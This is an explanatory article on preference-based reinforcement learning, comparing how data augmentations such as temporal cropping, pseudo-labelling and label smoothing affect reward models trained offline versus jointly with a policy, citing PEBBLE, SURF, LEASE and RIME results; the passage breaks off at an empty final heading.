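# Why data augmentation that helps offline reward learning can backfire when policy and reward are trained together

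## Learning a reward from comparisons, with a fixed dataset and with a changing policy

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number attached to each step it takes. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For a task such as cleaning a table, no one has a good formula for the reward, and an agent that maximises a poor one may do something its designers never wanted. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the core of what is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person watches two short recordings of behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward from many such choices, so no one has to write a formula.

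Human choices are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers use data augmentation, meaning any method that adds training comparisons or changes their labels without asking the person again. An augmentation that makes the learned reward more accurate on a fixed collection of recordings can still bring no gain, or do harm, when the policy and the reward are trained together, because of differences between the two training procedures.

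### From a comparison to a reward

A clip, which most papers call a segment, is a short run of states and actions from a trajectory. A comparison is a pair of clips with a label for the preferred one. The reward model is a network that scores each step, and a clip's score is the sum of its step scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and showed their judges clips of one to two seconds.

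The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, turns two such sums into a probability. For clips A and B with sums R(A) and R(B), the probability that the judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the judge's actual labels as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all comparisons:

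$$L = -\left[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

Here y is 1 if the judge preferred A, 0 if the judge preferred B, and 0.5 if the judge found them equally good.

Suppose the reward model scores the three steps of clip A at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and the three steps of clip B at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The sums are 2.0 and 1.0, and the difference of 1.0 gives A a probability of about 0.73 of being chosen. If the judge chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the judge chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the correction to the network is larger.

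Pairwise comparisons identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. In the example, adding 10 to every step raises both sums by 30 and leaves the probability at 0.73, because the clips have the same length. The label also covers the clip as a whole. If the judge chose A, the loss pushes all three of A's scores up equally, whichever step impressed the judge, yet the policy will later learn from those scores one step at a time. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note this mismatch in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training fits the reward model to rank trajectories, but the agent then uses it for something else, and the resulting policy may be suboptimal.

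### The offline procedure

Offline reward learning starts from trajectories that do not change. *Beyond Reward* (2023) describes the strict version, in which the agent may not act in the environment at all during training and the recordings may come from mediocre or even random policies. The procedure runs in one direction:

1. Take a fixed collection of trajectories that carry no rewards.
2. Pick pairs of clips from it and have a judge label them.
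3. Fit the reward model to these comparisons.
4. Run the finished reward model over the whole collection and record its score as the reward of each step.
5. Train a policy with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, one that learns from recorded steps alone.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, 2023) follows this order and adds active learning at step 2, so that the judge sees the pairs likely to be most informative. The approach is appealing largely because neither the reward learning nor the policy training needs a physical robot or an accurate simulator.

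A flawed reward model will produce a flawed policy here, but that policy cannot make the reward model worse, because it cannot change which clips are in the collection. Any comparisons held back from step 2 to test the reward model come from the same trajectories as the training comparisons.

### The joint procedure

In joint training, the policy generates the clips. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once: the policy acted and learned from the predicted rewards, a human compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, and the reward model learned from all the comparisons gathered so far. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

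The usual reference point for later work is *PEBBLE* (2021), an algorithm by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel. It proceeds as follows:

1. The policy explores before anyone has labelled anything. Its temporary reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state in its experience, so it earns more in places it has seldom visited.
2. The algorithm selects pairs of clips from stored experience, and the judge labels them. The new comparisons join the old ones.
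3. The reward model trains on the enlarged set of comparisons.
4. The updated reward model recomputes the reward of every step in the replay buffer, the store of the agent's past experience. This is relabelling.
5. The policy acts in the environment, adds the new steps to the buffer and learns from samples of it.
6. After a set number of steps the algorithm returns to step 2, as long as the budget of labels lasts.

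The version of PEBBLE in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, explores for 10,000 steps. On Walker, a task in which a simulated two-legged body learns to walk, clips are 50 steps long and labelling sessions take place every 20,000 steps. One setting allows 1,000 comparisons in sessions of 100.

The exploration phase is needed because an untrained policy moves at random, so its clips are incoherent and much alike, and a judge can convey little by comparing them. Relabelling is needed because PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience many times. Without relabelling, each stored step would keep the score from the reward model that was current when the agent took it, and the policy would learn from several inconsistent rewards at once. Christiano and colleagues instead used an algorithm that discards old experience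 after each update, but Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE did better than a method of that type in most of the benchmark's environments.

Relabelling updates the rewards but does not change the comparisons, so a label on two clumsy clips from the first session stays in the training set long after the policy has learned to walk.

Nothing in the loop naturally stops an error, because the reward model shapes the policy, the policy determines which clips exist, and those clips train the next reward model. An augmentation is applied only at step 3, but through steps 4 and 5 it affects what the judge sees in the next session. Christiano and colleagues showed how much the later sessions matter. When they gathered all comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score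 them, which led to endless identical rallies.

Language model training usually combines a fixed set of comparisons, as in the offline procedure, with a policy that keeps producing new responses, as in joint training. A written response takes the place of the clip, and the reward model gives the response a single score. In the standard pipeline, as Liu and colleagues describe it, developers first fit the reward model to human comparisons and then train the language model against it, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

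Many pipelines then repeat the sequence. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies training in rounds, each with new preference data, a newly trained reward model and further policy optimisation. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes reward-model training as a recurring part of online and iterative RLHF. This is a slower form of the joint loop, and the policy can change a great deal between one reward model and the next.

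### Simulated judges

Most experiments in this field use a program as the judge. The researcher picks a task whose true reward is known and hides that reward from the agent. The program answers each query by comparing the total true reward of the two clips. This is repeatable and needs no human labelers, but a judge that never errs is unrealistic. Lee and colleagues therefore defined six judges, a perfect one and five others that each differ from it in one way.

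| Judge | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | Draws its answer at random from the Bradley-Terry probability of the true rewards |
| Mistake | Answers as the oracle does, then flips the label with probability 0.1 |
| Skip | Declines to answer when neither clip earns enough true reward |
| Equal | Answers "equally good" when the true rewards are close |
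| Myopic | Gives more weight to the last steps of each clip |

The Stoc and Mistake judges make different kinds of labeling errors. The Stoc judge errs 27% of the time when the true sums are 2 and 1, but only about once in 8,000 queries when they are 10 and 1. The Mistake judge errs on a tenth of the pairs in both cases, so some of its errors are on pairs that any attentive person would label correctly. The Skip and Equal judges use thresholds that scale with the current policy's average return. This matters under joint training because the thresholds rise as the agent improves.

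Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and the rival method learned fairly efficiently from the Oracle, Skip and Equal judges but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On Quadruped, a harder walking task, the Skip and Equal judges were even more useful than the Oracle. It is less certain how well these results would hold with human judges. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics experiments, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On one task human labels were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour an upright posture.

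### Two yardsticks

Held-out comparison accuracy is the share of comparisons kept back from training in which the reward model gives the preferred clip the higher total reward. It is quick to compute and needs no policy, but it depends on where the pairs come from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models, stresses that the reward model scores only what the current policy produces during policy training, so accuracy on other material can be misleading. On-policy accuracy is accuracy on pairs in which both clips come from the current policy.

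True return is the total reward that the trained policy earns under the real objective. Researchers can measure it in simulated tasks, where they know the objective, and they use it only for evaluation. Lee and colleagues divide it by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a value of 1 means that the two agents earned the same return. Shin found that on many standard offline benchmarks even a trivial reward function yields a good policy, so a high return on those tasks is weak evidence that the reward model is accurate.

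Accuracy can rise while true return does not, partly because accuracy ignores margins. In the earlier example, sums of 1.01 and 1.00 would count as just as correct as 2.0 and 1.0. Language models are usually trained on a reward with policy gradient methods. Razin and colleagues proved that if the reward model barely separates the outputs the policy is likely to produce, the gradient is close to zero and training is slow. The minimum training time they derive for a given improvement scales with the variance of the rewards raised to the power −1/3. Other things equal, a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies that minimum by ten. For a simplified class of policies, they also show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

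Experimental results are mixed. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a study of robot learning, a network trained partly on preferences ranked successful trajectories above failed ones with about 98% accuracy on four tasks. Policies trained with that network's rewards averaged 19.4% on the study's measure of performance over training, compared with 36.7% for a variant trained on a different signal. The test is indirect because the rewards came from a separate output of the network, which estimates progress at each step, and not from its preference output.

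*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) used fixed datasets and found that its method learned to predict preferences as well as or better than four others, but the policies trained on its rewards were only competitive with those from the other methods. *ResponseRank* (2025), by contrast, found that a method that also learns how strong each preference is generally raised accuracy in four simulated control tasks, and the policies improved too. Higher accuracy is therefore some reason to expect a better policy, but the policy still has to be trained and measured.

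### The augmentations and the question

Temporal cropping shortens both clips in a comparison and keeps the original label. Pseudo-labelling uses the reward model to label pairs that no judge has seen. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) combined it with cropping. Label smoothing replaces a label of 0 or 1 with a softer target, such as 0.05 or 0.95. New comparisons can also be inferred from existing ones. For example, if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses this method.

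Such a method can improve a reward model on fixed data but sometimes fails to improve the policy under joint training. The question is when it succeeds and why it sometimes fails. Failure is not the rule. For example, Park and colleagues added their augmentations to PEBBLE and obtained large gains under joint training. But few studies measure the same augmentation in both settings. Most of the evidence comes from separate experiments with different tasks, judges and label budgets, and researchers have explained the difference between the settings more thoroughly than they have measured it.

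## Adding cropped clips and labels written by the reward model

SURF, by Park and colleagues, combines temporal cropping with pseudo-labels and changes only how PEBBLE fits its reward model. At least two other groups have since compared SURF with PEBBLE under joint training, and their results are less favourable to SURF than the original ones.

### One update of the reward model

The reward model in SURF consists of three small networks that start from different random weights. Each network gives every step a reward between −1 and 1, and the judge labels the pairs on which the three disagree most. At each labelling session the algorithm also draws unlabelled pairs at random from the agent's stored experience. It takes 10 times as many of these as labelled ones, or 100 times as many when the total budget is below 1,000 comparisons. An update then proceeds as follows:

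1. Draw a batch of labelled comparisons and four times as many unlabelled pairs.
2. For each labelled comparison, pick a length between 45 and 55 steps and cut a stretch of that length from each of the two 60-step clips. The two starting points are random and independent. Keep the judge's label.
3. For each unlabelled pair, compute from the full clips the probability P that A is better. The pseudo-label is A if P is above 0.5 and B otherwise.
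4. Ignore the pair unless the model gives the clip it chose a probability above a threshold τ. This threshold is 0.999 for the tasks Window Open, Sweep Into and Cheetah, and 0.99 for the others.
5. Crop the remaining pairs as in step 2, and train on them together with the labelled crops.

Both crops need the same length, because otherwise a constant added to every step's reward would no longer cancel out.

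The labelled and unlabelled pairs enter one loss. Let A′ and B′ be the crops, y the judge's label, ŷ the pseudo-label and L the cross-entropy loss on a single pair. Averaged over the batch, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SURF}} = L(A'_{\text{lab}}, B'_{\text{lab}}, y) + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[\max(P, 1-P) > \tau] \cdot L(A'_{\text{unl}}, B'_{\text{unl}}, \hat{y})$$

The middle factor is 1 for a pair that passes the threshold and 0 for any other pair. The weight λ is 1 in the main experiments. When the agent had to learn from camera images, Park and colleagues used weaker augmentations on most tasks, with λ at 0.1 and crops of 48 to 52 steps out of 54.

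Cropping is based on the idea that a judge who prefers one clip would probably still prefer it if both were slightly shorter or shifted in time. Pseudo-labels come from image classification, where training a model to make confident predictions on unlabelled examples has often made it more accurate. Park and colleagues added the threshold because wrong pseudo-labels act like a judge's mistakes, which were already known to do a lot of damage.

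### What the threshold measures

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a threshold on probability is a threshold on the gap between two reward sums:

$$P(A \succ B) > \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad R(A) - R(B) > \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

| Threshold τ | Required gap between the sums | Average gap per step over 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.97 | 3.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.08 |
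| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.12 |

With step rewards between −1 and 1, the summed rewards of two 60-step clips can differ by as much as 120, so a gap of 4.6 is small. The filter measures the gap between the reward model's own scores for the two clips, which can be large even when the model ranks them in the wrong order.

Suppose the true total of clip B is 1 higher than that of clip A, but the model overrates every step of A by 0.1, perhaps because it has learned to reward a certain posture. Over 60 steps the error adds up to 6, so the model scores A 5 higher than B. That gives A a 0.993 probability of being preferred, which passes the 0.99 threshold. Over 10 steps the same error would add up to only 1. Long clips therefore make it easier for a small, consistent error to produce high confidence.

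The confidence threshold would select mostly correct labels if the reward model were well calibrated, meaning that about 99 of every 100 labels it gives with 99% confidence are correct. SURF does not enforce calibration or report how many of the accepted pseudo-labels were correct.

A single accepted pseudo-label changes the model very little. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the gap has a size of one minus the probability the model gives the labelled clip. For a full-length pair above the 0.99 threshold, that is less than 0.01, though it can be larger after cropping if the model is less sure about the crops. If a judge chose the other clip in the full-length pair, the gradient would be at least 99 times as large and in the opposite direction. But the judge is unlikely to see that pair, because SURF selects pairs on which its three networks disagree, and they disagree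 little when all three confidently make the same mistake.

*PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning individual users' preferences, also trains on its own pseudo-labels, but it calibrates the reward model's scores before deciding which pseudo-labels to accept. It fits the calibration functions only to the labelled comparisons. The accepted labels then stay fixed for a whole round of training, and the reward model restarts from random weights before the next round. In SURF, the same networks generate new pseudo-labels at every update and immediately train on them.

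### When a crop reverses the true order

For example, two six-step clips might show a robot arm whose task is to open a window. In clip A, the arm fumbles and then opens the window at the last step, earning true step rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6. In clip B, it stays near the handle without opening the window and earns 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. A's total reward is 6 and B's is 5, so an error-free judge labels A as better. Each clip contains two five-step stretches, which gives four possible pairs of crops, and all four inherit the label "A is better".

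| Crop of A | Crop of B | True totals | Inherited label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five steps | First five steps | 0 against 5 | Wrong |
| First five steps | Last five steps | 0 against 4 | Wrong |
| Last five steps | First five steps | 6 against 5 | Right |
| Last five steps | Last five steps | 6 against 4 | Right |

Half of the crops contradict the true reward, even though the judge made no mistake. Cutting the same stretch from both clips would not help, because one of the two matching pairs also contradicts the true reward.

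More generally, let R\* be the true total of a clip, and let the crop remove reward d(A) from the preferred clip and d(B) from the other. The inherited label becomes wrong when

$$d(A) - d(B) > R^*(A) - R^*(B)$$

In the example, the winning margin is 1. A crop that cuts off A's last step lowers A's total by 6 and B's by at most 1.

The wrong crops also change what the reward model can learn from the comparison. The model can fit the label on the full clips by giving a high score to A's last step and leaving the fumbling at zero. When the crops contain only the first five steps of each clip, it can fit the label only by scoring the fumbling above the useful approach to the handle. A policy trained on those scores is rewarded for fumbling.

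Cropping is much safer when reward arrives steadily. If clip A earns 2 on every step and clip B earns 1, A has the higher total in every pair of equal-length crops. The Walker task is closer to this case because its true reward combines upright posture and forward speed, which earn reward throughout the clip.

SURF's crops are milder than those in the example because they keep at least 45 of 60 steps, so steps 16 to 45 appear in every crop. But if the algorithm draws lengths and starting points uniformly, only about 10% of crops contain the last step, and about half contain none of the last five. A success in those five steps is therefore missing from about half of the crops, and the label on those crops is wrong whenever the rest of the clip is worse than the other clip's crop.

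How often this happens depends on which clips the policy produces. Early in training the arm never opens the window, and clips differ in gradual ways, such as the distance between hand and handle. Losing a sixth of the steps seldom reverses such a difference. Later the policy starts to succeed occasionally, often near the end of a clip after much fumbling. The judge rightly prefers these clips because of a few steps, which a crop can easily remove. In tasks that end as soon as the agent succeeds, the success is always at the very end of the clip.

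The error rate may then fall again. A policy that opens the window early and keeps it open produces clips in which most steps earn a high reward, and cropping these clips does little harm. If this reasoning is right, cropping does the most damage when the policy has just begun to succeed and could learn from those first successes. In a fixed dataset the share of clips with a late success is constant, so accuracy on held-out comparisons is a single average and a poor measure of the damage at that stage. This argument is based on how cropping works, since the experiments below did not count reversed crops.

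### Pseudo-labels on recorded trajectories

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests pseudo-labels offline, without cropping. It uses 12 datasets of recorded movements, six from simulated walking and running bodies and six from a robot hand. For each dataset, it takes 100 comparisons from a published set of 2,000. People labelled the walking and running comparisons, while the labels for the robot hand came from the true reward.

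LEASE first trains a network on the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. During policy training, the current policy acts inside this learned simulator. The resulting clips form new pairs, which the reward model labels. LEASE keeps a pair only if three reward networks give the chosen clip an average probability above 0.85 for locomotion or 0.95 for the robot hand, and their probabilities are close, with a standard deviation below 0.05 or 0.08.

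This makes LEASE a partial test of the offline setting. The agent never acts in the real environment, and the human comparisons and recordings stay fixed, but the pseudo-labelled clips come from a policy that keeps changing.

For two locomotion datasets, Liu and colleagues plotted predicted reward against true reward at 500 points not used in training. With filtered pseudo-labels, the predictions fell closer to a straight line than with no augmentation. Unfiltered pseudo-labels squeezed the predictions into a narrow range and made them clearly worse than those of a model trained on the 100 comparisons alone. Liu and colleagues show these results only as scatter plots, with no numerical measure of accuracy.

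On three of the robot-hand datasets, pseudo-label accuracy averaged 85.4% without filters, 86.0% with the confidence filter alone, 85.1% with the agreement filter alone and 87.4% with both. Together the filters removed about one error in seven, and the confidence filter alone did almost nothing. The paper's text gives larger gains, up to 6.9%, that do not match its table. The accuracy figures appear to cover the whole preference datasets, so they do not show how many of the accepted labels were wrong.

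The policies improved as well, though unevenly. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

| Datasets and policy algorithm | 100 comparisons | 100 comparisons plus filtered pseudo-labels | 2,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, CQL | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| Locomotion, IQL | 65.2 | 66.4 | 77.9 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 59.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 67.1 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

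CQL and IQL are two standard algorithms for learning a policy from recorded steps. About 70% of the five-point gain in the first row comes from a single dataset, on which the score varied widely over three random seeds. When Liu and colleagues ran the published code behind the last column with only 100 comparisons, it averaged 62.8 on the same datasets, and the gain over that baseline is 1.6 points.

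A worse reward model did not always produce a worse policy. On the two datasets with scatter plots, unfiltered pseudo-labels raised the CQL scores slightly above those without augmentation, from 53.6 to 55.0 and from 48.3 to 49.9. They lowered the IQL scores, from 56.0 to 53.9 and from 59.1 to 54.5. Extra preference data also has little effect on scores in some of these benchmarks. On one of the hopping datasets, ten times as many comparisons barely changed the score.

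Liu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the reward model's expected loss, which shows what pseudo-labels trade against each other. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + \eta\,\Omega + 4C + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2(N_l + N_u)}}$$

Here η is the share of pseudo-labels that are wrong, Ω is the largest possible loss on any pair, and C measures how flexible the class of reward models is. N_l and N_u are the numbers of labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs. Increasing the total from 100 pairs to 10,000 by pseudo-labelling divides the last term by ten but leaves ηΩ unchanged.

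The training loss does not show such errors. If the model assigns probability 0.99 to the wrong clip and trains on its own label, that pair adds 0.01 to the loss, whereas with the correct label it would add 4.6. The proof also assumes that the pairs are drawn independently from one distribution, which does not hold for clips from a changing policy.

### Joint training with an error-free judge

Park and colleagues tested SURF with the Oracle judge on six tasks from Meta-world, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, and three locomotion tasks, with five runs each. SURF beat PEBBLE on all nine with the same number of comparisons. On Window Open, SURF with 400 comparisons matched an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE fell far short with 400 and had needed 2,500 in earlier experiments.

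They also tested cropping and pseudo-labels separately. On Walker with 100 comparisons, each improved PEBBLE on its own, and the combination did best. The same held on Window Open with 400 comparisons and on Hammer, in which the arm drives a screw into a wall, with 10,000. These experiments give the clearest evidence in favour of the two augmentations under joint training, because they change one thing at a time and measure the policy's true return or success rate.

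The advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 comparisons and smaller with 200 or 400. Thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 gave similar results on Walker, but 0.95 did worse. Park and colleagues suggest that a choice between two options needs a stricter threshold than image classification, where 0.95 is common. Performance also dropped slightly when they raised the number of unlabelled pairs per labelled pair in each batch from four to seven, which they attribute to overfitting to the unlabelled data. Cropping helped with every range of crop lengths they tried, though the widest range did slightly worse than the next widest.

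When Park and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the states in each clip and kept the labels, PEBBLE did worse on Walker than with no augmentation. Multiplying the states by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped, though less than cropping did. Neither method improved results when combined with cropping. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, which may have changed the states so much that they no longer matched the label. Park and colleagues suggest noisy inputs as a possible cause, but they report no accuracy for any of their reward models and no results on a fixed dataset, so we can't tell whether the same noise would also have failed offline.

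*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used cropping more heavily. Its method, QPA, makes 20 crops of 35 to 45 steps from every labelled pair of 50-step clips. QPA's other two components make the comparisons and the policy updates draw more on the agent's recent behaviour. When Hu and colleagues added the components to PEBBLE one after another, cropping improved the results in most cases but not all. They also tested 0, 10, 20 and 100 crops per comparison. Twenty usually worked well, and more crops did not reliably help. This is consistent with the fact that every crop of a pair repeats the same judgement, so extra crops add little new information.

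Hu and colleagues also compared SURF itself with PEBBLE, using SURF's released code and published settings and an error-free judge. SURF had the higher average in nine of the 15 combinations of task and label budget, and the lower in the other six. On Walker, SURF averaged 544 against PEBBLE's 205 with 60 comparisons, and 611 against 389 with 100. SURF had the lower average on all three Meta-world tasks, including Door Open, where its success rate was 50% against PEBBLE's 80%.

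Those Meta-world results are weak evidence of harm. With five seeds and a standard deviation of about 40 points for each method, a 30-point difference on Door Open could easily be chance. With that much spread, the experiment also did not reproduce the consistent gains that Park and colleagues reported for robot-arm tasks. The number of labels may partly explain why. The clearest gains came with 60 to 150 comparisons on Walker and 600 on a running task for a four-legged body, while the Meta-world tasks used 2,000 or 3,000. On Humanoid, where a simulated human body learns to stand up, SURF was slightly ahead with 5,000 comparisons and behind with 10,000, again with wide spreads.

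*Residual Reward Models* (2025) tested SURF with and without an extra reward built from prior knowledge, such as the distance between an object and its target. The extra reward improved SURF's results on two Meta-world tasks, Button Press with 2,000 comparisons and Sweep Into with 5,000. Because the comparison varied only that reward, it does not show whether SURF's cropping and pseudo-labels helped.

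### Joint training with flipped labels

SURF does much worse when the judge makes mistakes. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared SURF with PEBBLE on six tasks, using the label-flipping Mistake judge at five error rates up to 30% and running each method ten times. The table gives averages over the five error rates, with standard deviations. The first three rows show true return, and the last three show the success rate in per cent.

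| Task | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 ± 193 | 211 ± 195 |
| Cheetah | 605 ± 127 | 341 ± 178 |
| Quadruped | 209 ± 107 | 126 ± 40 |
| Button Press | 50.1 ± 29.5 | 42.6 ± 27.6 |
| Sweep Into | 19.1 ± 29.8 | 16.0 ± 22.9 |
| Hammer | 26.2 ± 32.1 | 11.4 ± 22.8 |

SURF has the lower average on every task. The difference is large on Walker and Cheetah, but on Button Press and Sweep Into it is small compared with the spread, which includes the variation between error rates.

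Averaging over five error rates also obscures which rates cause the damage. Cheng and colleagues note that some of the methods built on PEBBLE matched or beat it when errors were rare but became ineffective as errors grew more frequent. They conclude that methods designed to need fewer labels depend too heavily on those labels being right. RUNE and MRN, two other PEBBLE extensions in the comparison, use neither cropping nor pseudo-labels, yet both also averaged below PEBBLE on all six tasks, so some of SURF's deficit may have little to do with augmentation. But SURF came last of the four methods on the three locomotion tasks, and on Walker it was far behind both RUNE (584) and MRN (537).

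The augmentations could make label errors worse. With 500 comparisons and an error rate of 10%, about 50 labels are wrong. Cropping turns each into many slightly different training examples with the same wrong label, whereas 50 new comparisons would mostly have correct labels. Pseudo-labels then apply what the reward model learned from those examples to pairs that no judge has seen. The experiment used SURF's usual thresholds of 0.99 and 0.999, which Park and colleagues had chosen for a judge that makes no mistakes.

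A rough comparison of results from two laboratories suggests the same thing. On Walker, with 60 error-free comparisons, Hu and colleagues reported scores of 544 for SURF and 205 for PEBBLE. With 500 or 1,000 comparisons, some of them flipped, Cheng and colleagues reported averages of 211 for SURF and 692 for PEBBLE. More labels of lower quality helped PEBBLE and hurt SURF, although the two studies may also differ in other ways.

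This matters because real judges make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues asked five students without a background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts. Some of those disagreements may reflect a different view of what a good backflip looks like.

The comparison does not identify the cause. Cheng and colleagues tested SURF only as a whole, so cropping, pseudo-labels or the two together could be responsible. They did not run it with an error-free judge at the same budgets, which were large by the standards of the original Walker experiments, where SURF's advantage had already narrowed at 400 comparisons. They also did not fit the same reward models to the same flawed labels on a fixed set of trajectories. Repeating and extending label errors would harm a reward model offline too,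 so without that control nobody can say how much of the loss on Walker and Cheetah came from training the policy and the reward model together.

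## Softening the preference labels

Label smoothing changes only the judge's labels, making each 0 or 1 less extreme. Machine-learning researchers often use it to stop a network from fitting wrong labels too closely. In PEBBLE's training loop, smoothing has made little measurable difference when the judge makes mistakes. Results have been better for methods that combine smoothing with something else or soften some labels more than others.

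### The best-fitting reward gap

Smoothing with strength r replaces the label y with

$$q = (1-r)\,y + \frac{r}{2}$$

A smoothing strength of 0.1 turns a label of 1 into 0.95 and a label of 0 into 0.05, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. Cheng and colleagues used this formula, and Lee and colleagues wrote the same target as 0.9y + 0.05. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced SEER, which also uses 0.95 by default. Smoothing strength therefore does not explain why their results differ.

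Let Δ be the reward gap R(A) − R(B), and P the probability the model gives to A. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the gap is

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = P - q$$

The loss is lowest where P equals q. For a target of 0.95 this gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$$

With a hard label, q is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Bai and colleagues argue that training toward an infinite gap makes the reward model overfit. PEBBLE bounds the reward at each step, which caps the gap, but for two 50-step clips the cap is 100, about 34 times the gap that best fits a smoothed label.

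### Wrong labels in a fixed dataset

A neural network trained on a few hundred comparisons can usually fit all of them, including the wrong ones. Suppose a judge mistakenly prefers a stumbling walk to a steady one, and no other comparison covers similar clips. With a hard label, training keeps widening the reward gap in favour of the stumbling clip, and other clips with similar steps gain reward too. With a target of 0.95, the stumbling clip still scores higher, but the gap stops widening at 2.94.

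Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found a benefit of this kind on fixed data in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons between chatbot replies, and ranked the labels by how strongly the models agreed with them. They then softened only the tenth with the least agreement, moving 0.05 or 0.2 of the target to the other reply. Held-out accuracy rose faster than with hard labels and stayed stable. This was a favourable test, because they softened the labels most likely to be wrong.

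Smoothing does little to weaken a wrong label's influence when the model already disagrees with it. *Provably Robust DPO*, a 2024 paper on noisy feedback, derives the smoothed loss as an approximation to a loss that models the judge's errors directly. If the judge errs 5% of the time, the probability of the label "A is better" is 0.95P + 0.05(1 − P), and the direct method minimises its negative logarithm. The smoothed loss is an upper bound on this loss, but the two have very different slopes when P is small. The table shows how strongly one label pushes the gap in its own favour.

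| Model's probability for the labelled clip | Hard label | Smoothed label | Loss that models 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

The last row shows a good reward model given a flipped label. Smoothing reduces the push by 5%, and the direct method by 85%.

Smoothing also changes little when the dataset contains many similar pairs. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the average hard label for such pairs is 0.70, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. Smoothing lowers the average to 0.68 and the gap to 0.75, but the better clip still ranks first. Smoothing should therefore help most when comparisons are so sparse that the model can memorise individual errors.

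### What a learning policy may lose

Smoothing could harm a learning policy in ways that accuracy on a fixed dataset would not show. The harms described here are conjectures based on the formulas, and the experiments with PEBBLE and SEER do not isolate them.

Two reward models can rank clips equally accurately but assign different reward gaps between them, and the size of those gaps affects what the policy learns. SAC, which trains PEBBLE's policy, adds a bonus for unpredictable actions to keep the agent exploring. Suppose random thrashing earns 0.1 more of this bonus per step than steady walking. If the reward model gives the walking clip a 0.999 probability of being preferred, the reward gap is 6.9, or 0.14 per step over 50 steps, so walking has the higher total of reward and bonus. If the gap is 2.94, it is only 0.06 per step, and thrashing has the higher total. Many versions of SAC adjust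 the weight of the bonus during training, which could offset part of this effect.

Smoothing compresses some reward differences more than others, so rescaling the rewards can't restore them all. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. Each smoothed label on its own is best fit by a reward gap of 2.94, but the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. The total loss is lowest when A is 2.3 above B and B is 2.3 above C, which puts A 4.6 above C. Under joint training, the clips being compared may range from falling over to running well, and smoothing could compress the differences between the best clips, which are the ones a nearly competent policy needs most.

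Uniform softening also gives clear and doubtful pairs the same target. For the Stoc judge, which errs mostly on close pairs, a target of 0.95 is too low when the true sums are 10 and 1 and too high when they are 2 and 1.

Smoothing can also prevent pseudo-labelling, because a model that has fitted its smoothed labels assigns the preferred clip a probability of about 0.95, below the usual pseudo-label thresholds of 0.99 and 0.999. An unlabelled pair can pass only if its clips differ more than those in the labelled pairs. In the three-clip example, A against C just reaches 0.99, but the neighbouring pairs stay near 0.91.

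### Flipped labels under joint training

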